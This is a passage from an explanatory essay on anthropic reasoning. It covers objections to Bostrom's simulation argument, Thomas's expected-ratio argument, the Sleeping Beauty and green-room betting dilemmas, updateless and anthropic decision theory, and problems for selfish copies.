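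Bostrom's *The simulation argument* (2005) replies to Weatherson. Thomas's *Simulation Expectation* (2024) describes the central argument: where most people are simulated, illusions are so common that nobody who knows this can take appearances at face value. The unsimulated woman is right about the dagger, but she can't use it to show that she is unsimulated. The argument works well for someone who knows that most people are simulated, but it is less clear that it helps if that is only a possibility.

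Chalmers, in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, holds that most of our beliefs would be true in a perfect simulation. As Thomas explains, this suggests another answer to Weatherson. When a simulated woman says "eyes", she refers to whatever organs people in her world see with, so she has eyes too, and having eyes is no evidence for or against being simulated.

Weatherson also uses an artificial property to show how much the principle assumes. A woman knows that over 90% of people are simulated. Last night she stubbed her toe while drinking vodka in a rocking chair, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings, and almost certainly nobody else has had quite that experience. Call someone a "suman" if they are unsimulated and have had the experience, or simulated and haven't. Since hardly anyone has had it, nearly all simulated people are sumans, so sumans make up, say, over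 85% of people. If she applies the principle to both properties, she must be at least 75% confident that she is both simulated and a suman. But she knows she has had the experience, so she can't be both.

The natural response is that her evening is relevant to whether she is a suman but not to whether she is simulated. Weatherson asks what justifies the second claim, and warns that lacking a reason to think evidence relevant is not a reason to think it irrelevant. For ordinary experiences, Bostrom's defenders can answer that ancestor-simulations imitate human history, so they should contain odd evenings about as often as the original did. If 90% of people are simulated and such an evening is equally likely in either group, it is about 81 times less likely for sumans than for everyone else. Her evening is then strong evidence about whether she is a suman, but no evidence about whether she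 is simulated. This answer doesn't cover evidence of Williamson's kind, which simulated people would lack however well the simulation imitated history.

### Can a simulated person know what computers can do?

Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, argues that Bostrom's argument requires you to trust some of your evidence and doubt the rest. You need good evidence about the physical limits of computers to accept the count of simulated minds, but you can apply the indifference principle only if you lack good evidence that you have two physical hands. Birch sees no reason to trust your evidence about physics but not your evidence about your hands. If you are simulated, the physics you have studied belongs to the simulation, and the computer running the simulation may obey quite different laws.

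A simulated person could be sure only that somebody can run at least one simulation. They might try to work out a minimum for real computing power, since every computer inside a simulation runs on a real one that must be at least as powerful. Birch replies that the simulators needn't build the huge machines that simulated people believe to be possible. They only need to make such machines seem possible, which they could do by simulating the experiences of a single observer.

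Bostrom could retreat to the claim that either you are simulated or your evidence about computers is sound. Birch tests this by changing the DNA example. You hear that 60% of people carry the sequence, but you also learn that only non-carriers are reliably told the true figure. Birch thinks nothing supports keeping your credence in being a carrier at 60% or higher. You have reason to trust the figure only if you have reason to think you are a non-carrier, and in that case you shouldn't be relying on indifference.

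Birch allows an exception for exact duplicates of the kind Elga describes. If you and a simulated duplicate inhabit the same world and have the same beliefs about physics, those beliefs are equally true whether you are the original or the duplicate, so not knowing which you are is no reason to doubt them. But an ancestor-simulation is unlikely to contain an exact duplicate of you.

Cosmologists also worry about arguments that undermine their own evidence. A Boltzmann brain is a conscious arrangement of matter that forms by chance. Some theories imply that the universe is so large that most beings with your experiences are Boltzmann brains. If you conclude that you are one, your memories of cosmology are random. If you conclude that you aren't, it seems you should trust the cosmology, which leads you back to thinking that you probably are. Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*,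 argues that this instability is an illusion.

In Elga's main example, you swallow a pill from a bottle that you think contains aspirin, then read on the label that it contains Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random descriptions on pill bottles. If you were certain beforehand that you would see such a label only if you had taken the drug, you can now be certain that you took it. This conclusion depends only on how likely you were to have the experience in each case, so you don't have to trust your eyes to reach it. If you had also taken seriously many other explanations, such as a mislabelled bottle or failing eyesight, you should be confident that something is wrong, but not confident of any particular explanation.

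The same reasoning applies to simulations. Evidence can coherently support the hypothesis that you are simulated even if, on that hypothesis, it is a poor guide to the outside world. Whether it does depends on how likely simulated people are to have that evidence compared with unsimulated people. In the Boltzmann case, this comparison may favour the ordinary view of ourselves, because brains formed at random would have such varied experiences that an orderly life like yours would be extremely improbable for any of them. That doesn't help against ancestor-simulations, because their makers design them to contain orderly lives. Still, Birch objects that the evidence doesn't support a high credence in being simulated, and showing that such a credence is coherent doesn't answer this objection.

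### What the choice of rule does

Someone who accepts both the count and the indifference principle must still decide how to weigh worlds with different numbers of people. Suppose you initially find two worlds equally likely. Both have the same number of original people, but one has no simulations and the other has 99 simulated people for every original.

Under Bostrom's reasoning, each world keeps a probability of 50%, and the second world's 50% is divided equally among its inhabitants. Since 99% of them are simulated, your credence in being simulated is 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5%. A thirder instead gives equal weight to every position you might occupy in either world. For each position in the first world there are 100 in the second, 99 of them simulated, so your credence in being simulated is 99/101, or about 98%.

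| | Unsimulated, in the world without simulations | Unsimulated, in the world with simulations | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's reasoning | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| Thirder reasoning | about 1% | about 1% | about 98% |

This is the Sleeping Beauty problem with 100 wakings after tails. In *Simulation and self-location*, Peter Lewis and Fallis (2023) use the parallel against Bostrom and Chalmers, who both consider it moderately likely that we are simulated. Lewis and Fallis argue that the two philosophers' premises, combined with the orthodox thirder treatment of self-location, imply that we are almost certainly simulated. Bostrom can reply that he isn't a thirder, since his hybrid view leaves Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 when she wakes. Thirders can't give that reply, but they could reject the premises about simulations, or they could take the conclusion as a reason to doubt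 their own rule, as critics of the presumptuous philosopher do.

### Thomas's argument from expected ratios

Thomas reaches the stronger conclusion in a way meant to avoid Birch's objection. If you are unsimulated, your evidence about computers is evidence about real ones, and you can use it in the ordinary way to estimate how likely people are to simulate lives like yours. If, on that assumption, you give a 1% chance to there being a million simulated people for every unsimulated one, and a 99% chance to there being none, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. Thomas proves that, under certain conditions, the odds that you are simulated are at least as high as this expected ratio.

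To see why, compare three possibilities:

- There are no simulations and you are unsimulated. Give this a weight of 99.
- There are simulations and you are unsimulated. This has a weight of 1, because you gave simulations a 1% chance on the supposition that you are unsimulated.
- There are simulations and you are simulated. This has a weight of 1,000,000, because in that world there are a million simulated people for every unsimulated one.

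The odds that you are simulated are therefore 1,000,000 to 100, or 10,000 to 1. They could be higher, because the list may leave out other ways of being simulated.

The argument depends heavily on the 1% being your credence given that you are unsimulated. Someone who reasons about Beauty as David Lewis did would apply the 1% before considering who they are. Learning that they are unsimulated would then be strong evidence that there are no simulations, just as learning that it is Monday is evidence for heads. It would reduce the 1% to about one in 100 million and the expected ratio to about 0.01. Thomas's starting point therefore resembles Elga's claim that Beauty should go by the coin's ordinary chance once she knows it is Monday. A halfer who rejects Elga's claim can also reject Thomas's starting point.

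The proof also bears on Birch's DNA example. Suppose that when the true figure is 60%, carriers hear "60%" as often as non-carriers do. Then, if you are a non-carrier, 60% of the people who hear what you heard are carriers, and the proof implies that your credence in being a carrier should be at least 60% after all. Ancestor-simulations plausibly meet a similar condition, because simulated people would see much the same evidence about computers as the people they imitate.

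Thomas's conclusion depends on four conditions:

- On the supposition that you are unsimulated, the expected ratio is high within a chosen reference class. Thomas provisionally uses people living on minor variants of 21st-century Earth.
- If you knew only that you belonged to this class and that the ratio within it was *r*, your odds of being simulated would be *r* to 1.
- The rest of your evidence makes little difference to those odds or to the expected ratio.
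- The class contains a finite number of people.

The second condition is a form of indifference, so Adlam would deny that it is compulsory. The fourth may fail if the universe is infinite. Thomas worries most about a conflict between the first and the third. Astronomers tell us that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless, but simulators could save effort by building a small inhabited region and faking the rest. If the reference class includes only people whose universe really is vast, few simulated people will belong to it and the expected ratio will be low. If the class is wider, the astronomers' finding seems to give you further evidence that you are unsimulated, which the definition of the class doesn't include.

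Thomas tentatively suggests that your evidence may be only that the universe appears vast, or that someone with such a high expected ratio isn't in a position to know that it really is. This is Weatherson's dispute about evidence, applied to galaxies instead of eyes. To bring odds of 10,000 to 1 that you are simulated down to even, you would need evidence 10,000 times likelier for unsimulated people than for simulated ones. The appearance of a vast universe is not that strong, but knowledge that the universe is vast could be, if simulators almost always fake the vastness.

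Thomas also argues, against a common view, that finding simulations in our own world could make it less likely that we are simulated. Bostrom says that if we ran ancestor-simulations ourselves, we would have strong evidence against the first two statements in his disjunction and would have to conclude that we are simulated. Thomas points out that most simulated worlds might contain no simulations of their own. Suppose the people in one original world create 100 simulated worlds, each of which contains 100 more, which contain none. If the worlds are equally populous and you know all this, your odds of being simulated begin at 10,100 to 1. Finding simulations in your own world rules out your being in one of the 10,000 worlds at the bottom, so the odds fall to 100 to 1.

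## Green and red rooms: choosing when copies of you make the same choice

If a duplicate of you is in exactly your state and faces the same choice, the two of you will presumably choose the same way. You are therefore deciding for both of you, and it is no longer obvious how you should use your credence about which one you are.

Wei Dai gives an example with vaccines on the forum LessWrong. Someone copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives whoever presses it vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. You want at least one of you to get a vaccine that works. You should press C, because your counterpart will press it too and the two of you will get different vaccines.

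Suppose exactly one of the vaccines works and you have no idea which. Whichever button you both press, each of you has a 1/2 chance of being protected. If you value what happens in each room separately, and weight it by the probability that you are in that room, all three buttons are equally good. C's only advantage is that it guarantees that exactly one of you is protected.

Ordinary decision theory adds up probability-weighted values in this way, and it relies on the axiom of independence. If you prefer one outcome to another, the axiom requires you to keep that preference when there is a fixed chance that some third outcome will happen instead. The axiom makes sense when only one possibility is real, but here both rooms are real, and the value of getting vaccine A in one depends on what happens in the other.

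You can avoid the problem by valuing whole outcomes, such as "we get one of each", but then the probability that you are the original doesn't affect the decision. Wei Dai concluded that it isn't clear what people disagree about when they argue over such probabilities in the Sleeping Beauty problem or the simulation argument. The example alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a credence can be meaningful and still be irrelevant to one decision. A dilemma from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another LessWrong writer, is more troubling, because acting on the credence there seems to lead to a bad decision.

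### A bet in the green rooms

Twenty copies of you are going to wake up. If a fair coin lands heads, 18 will wake in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it lands tails, 2 will wake in green rooms and 18 in red. You wake in a green room. This is nine times as likely given heads as given tails, so your credence in heads should rise from 50% to 90%. SSA and SIA agree on this, because there are twenty copies either way.

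The experimenter now offers everyone in a green room the same deal. If they all accept, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care equally about all the copies.

| | Green rooms | Red rooms | Total if everyone asked accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 18 gain $1 | 2 lose $3 | +$12 |
| Tails | 2 gain $1 | 18 lose $3 | −$52 |

Before you go to sleep, accepting has an expected value of 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 52 = −$20, so you hope your copies will decline. Once you have seen the green walls, accepting seems to be worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = +$5.60. But you already knew that, however the coin landed, some copy would wake in a green room and reason this way.

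The conflict doesn't depend on how you feel about your copies. Suppose you care only about the number of paperclips in the world, and the deal creates one paperclip if the coin landed heads and destroys three if it landed tails. Accepting has an expected value of −1 paperclip beforehand, but it seems to be +0.6 when you are in a green room.

The problem doesn't depend on copying either. Twenty people could each draw a marble from a bucket that contains either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green could be offered the same deal. The figures are identical, although all twenty know exactly who they are. Almost everyone would agree that a person who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that most of the marbles were green. That suggests the credence is right and the mistake is in how the person uses it.

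### Choosing a policy instead of an action

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), which avoids the conflict. LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one with the best policy, judged by its prior beliefs. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each possible observation. In the green and red rooms, the policy of accepting on seeing green is worth −$20, and declining is worth $0. An agent who follows UDT therefore declines, even after waking in a green room.

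Such an agent still uses evidence, because its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. Suppose that each person in a green room could instead make a private bet, winning $1 if the coin landed heads and losing $3 if it landed tails. The policy of betting when you see green would have an expected total value of 0.5 × 18 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 × 3 = $6, so UDT recommends it. Ordinary updating recommends it too, since each bet has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = $0.60. *Towards a New Decision Theory* gives a similar example, in which an agent predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn and the best policy gives the same predictions as Bayes' theorem.

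Wei Dai framed UDT for an AI that knows its own source code, because the same program can run in many places and its output affects all of them. Some defenders of UDT therefore describe it as a way to reason without indexical uncertainty. They identify "you" with the decision procedure rather than with any body or machine that runs it. There is only one procedure, so you don't need to ask which copy you are. You only need to know what the world is like and what would follow, everywhere in it, from each choice the procedure could make.

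In the simulation argument, this means choosing for your simulated and unsimulated copies together and giving most weight to the places where your choice matters most. Wei Dai once thought this could mean acting mostly as if you were unsimulated, but fifteen years later he considered the two kinds of copy about equally important.

UDT also has consequences that are harder to accept. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so under UDT you should pay the $100, even though you know you will get nothing in return.

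### Counting only your share

There is a way to resolve the green-room dilemma without giving up the 90%. Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that each person who decides is responsible for only a share of the joint result. If the coin landed heads, you are one of 18 people who produce a gain of $12. If it landed tails, you are one of two who produce a loss of $52. Accepting is then worth

0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = 0.6 − 2.6 = −$2,

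and you decline, as you had planned. The $2 is the original $20 divided by ten, the average number of people in green rooms. It works because the number of people in green rooms enters the calculation twice. It makes heads nine times as likely as tails, and it makes your share of the result nine times smaller.

Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, and it does look contrived at first. Everyone asked has to accept, so any one of them can prevent the whole loss by refusing, and it isn't obvious why that person should count only half of it.

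In the marble version, suppose the other nineteen people are certain to accept if they draw green. If you do the same, the expected result is −$20. If you alone decline whenever you draw green, it is −$22.80, because you mostly block the deal when it would have made money. Accepting is therefore better given what the others are doing, and $5.60 is the correct value of accepting once you hold a green marble. But that figure holds only if everyone else's acceptance is fixed. Copies who are bound to choose alike are choosing a plan for all twenty people, and $5.60 isn't the value of such a plan.

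Economists had argued about a similar problem years earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, discuss a driver who should leave the motorway at the second exit. He can't tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

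*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest when *p* is 2/3. On this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so when he comes to an exit, his credence that it is the first should be 3/5. But if he now uses that credence to choose a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he will prefer 1/3.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no inconsistency. They say the driver can choose only what he does at the exit in front of him, and must take his behaviour at the other one as given. If he would continue there with probability 2/3, continuing now is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving now is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. He therefore has no reason to depart from the plan, even with such credences.

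This shows that the best plan passes their test, but Wei Dai points out in a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) that other plans can pass it too. Accepting the deal in the green rooms passes if everyone else accepts. Piccione and Rubinstein also ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-off when he will reason the same way if he meets identical circumstances further down the road, a question that is even more pressing for exact copies.

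### What should Beauty pay for a ticket?

People often try to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem by asking how Beauty should bet. Suppose each time she wakes she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she would pay at most 1/3 of a dollar, perhaps her credence in heads is 1/3.

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, argues that her price depends on what she wants, and that she can work it out without any credence about which waking this is. (Armstrong's own ticket pays on tails, which makes no difference to the reasoning.) On Sunday, Beauty knows that the coin is fair and that she will make the same choice at every waking. If she buys at price *x*, she gains 1 − *x* after heads and loses *x* twice after tails. If she adds up her gains and losses over wakings, the plan is worth

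0.5(1 − *x*) − 0.5(2*x*) = 0.5 − 1.5*x*,

so she breaks even at 1/3. If she cares about the average result per waking, the two losses after tails count as one. The plan is then worth 0.5 − *x*, and she breaks even at 1/2. Beauty can therefore bet like a thirder or a halfer without being either.

The reference class also has a counterpart here, the group that Beauty averages over. If she averages over 100 other people as well as her own wakings, her break-even price falls from 50 cents to about 34, which matches the credence that SSA gives her when the reference class includes 100 ordinary mornings. Armstrong compares the difficulty of choosing a reference class to an average utilitarian's difficulty in deciding whose welfare to average. Adlam's idea of a self-locating credence as a "caring measure" is similar.

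Anthropic decision theory extends this approach to agents who aren't identical. The agents look for a belief linking their choices, such as "we will all decide the same way", that will come true if they all hold it. They then choose the best joint plan, using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds. Armstrong describes this as UDT applied to self-locating problems, and uses it to make the presumptuous philosopher less strange. If the larger universe contained a trillion times as many philosophers, all making the same bet, a philosopher who wanted to maximize the group's total winnings would bet on the larger universe at very long odds, without thinking it any more likely.

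The price Beauty would pay for a ticket depends on her credence and on whether she counts only that ticket or the tickets she would buy at both wakings. So even if we know that she adds up her winnings, the price doesn't reveal her credence.

| Credence in heads | Counts only this ticket | Counts the tickets at both wakings |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

Causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes, leads to the first column of prices. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice indicates about other choices, leads to the second. Thirders and halfers can both reach the Sunday price of 1/3. A thirder who would pay only 1/5 has made the green-room mistake of counting the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her losses. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), a post, argues that such clashes don't refute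 SIA because there are independent reasons to accept SIA as a rule about what to believe.

*Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) gives another betting argument for thirders, taken from Christopher Hitchcock. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins slightly more than $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, he offers one that wins slightly more than $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer who judges each bet by itself will accept them all. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins about $10. If it lands tails, she wins about $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way she is about $5 poorer. A thirder would refuse the bets offered at her wakings. But so would a halfer who realized that she would be making the same bet twice after tails, so the argument counts against judging each bet by itself, not against a credence of 1/2.

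Abramowitz objects to another assumption in such arguments, which is that Beauty should maximize her expected winnings. If she could stake any fraction of her wealth on tails at even odds, that aim would have her stake everything at each waking, and the first heads would ruin her. Over many repetitions, she does better to maximize the rate at which her wealth grows. If she stakes a fraction *b* each time, one experiment that lands heads and one that lands tails together multiply her wealth by

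(1 − *b*)(1 + *b*)².

This is greatest when *b* is 1/3. She gets that answer on Sunday, when her credence in heads is 1/2 and she expects to bet twice after tails. She gets it again on waking if her credence in heads is then 1/3 and she considers a single bet, so her plan doesn't change. Abramowitz also proves that no bookmaker can guarantee a loss to a thirder who accepts only bets that would make her wealth grow, whereas a halfer who follows the same rule and judges each bet separately remains vulnerable. The result supports the thirder's odds for someone whose winnings carry over from one waking to the next, but it doesn't apply to someone who doesn't care what her other wakings win or lose.

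### Caring only about yourself

So far, the copies have wanted the same things. If they are selfish, the best policy is much harder to identify, because "me" refers to someone different for each of them.

Armstrong finds that selfishness isn't well defined in these cases. Suppose heads creates one woman, who is equally likely to be Beauty or an identical woman called Snow White, and tails creates both. Beauty is offered a ticket that costs *x* and pays 1 on heads. If she cares only about her own body, a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. The ticket is then worth 0.25(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x* to her, and she breaks even at a price of 1/3. If she instead identifies with whoever has her psychology when only one of them exists, the ticket is worth 0.5(1 − *x*) − 0.5*x*, and she breaks even at 1/2.

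Wei Dai raises a more basic problem in a discussion of the post *Where do selfish values come from?*. You are about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two people will choose between one unit of pleasure for themselves and two units for the other. If you are selfish, you now want the chooser to pick the two units for the other person, because you might become either of them. But after the copying, a selfish chooser will take the one unit. You would therefore want to become less selfish before being copied.

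A selfish agent can be built to have no wish to change itself if its goals include, from the start, a detailed description of the individual it should care about. UDT can work with such goals because they concern what happens in the world and don't use the word "me". But Wei Dai points out that humans aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains. Another drawback appears if Dr. Evil and his duplicate both follow UDT and have goals that refer to the man on the moon. Both will ignore the threat, since surrendering would spoil that man's plans and the torture would happen to someone else. The duplicate will then be tortured for the sake of a man he has never met, even though he is as selfish as Dr. Evil in every way he can detect.

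Some defenders of UDT reply that a rational person would commit in advance to caring about any future copies. On this view, refusing is like enjoying yourself today in a way that leaves you worse off tomorrow. The reply works for someone who knows that the copying is coming, but Dr. Evil learned of his duplicate only from the message. By then two people were reading it, each concerned with what would happen to himself.

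Wei Dai has come to regard this as one of several unsolved problems for UDT. Humans seem to care about themselves in particular, but UDT assumes that agents have no such preferences. UDT also turns the dispute between thirders and halfers into a difference in preferences, and Wei Dai questions whether that is right and, if so, where those preferences come from.
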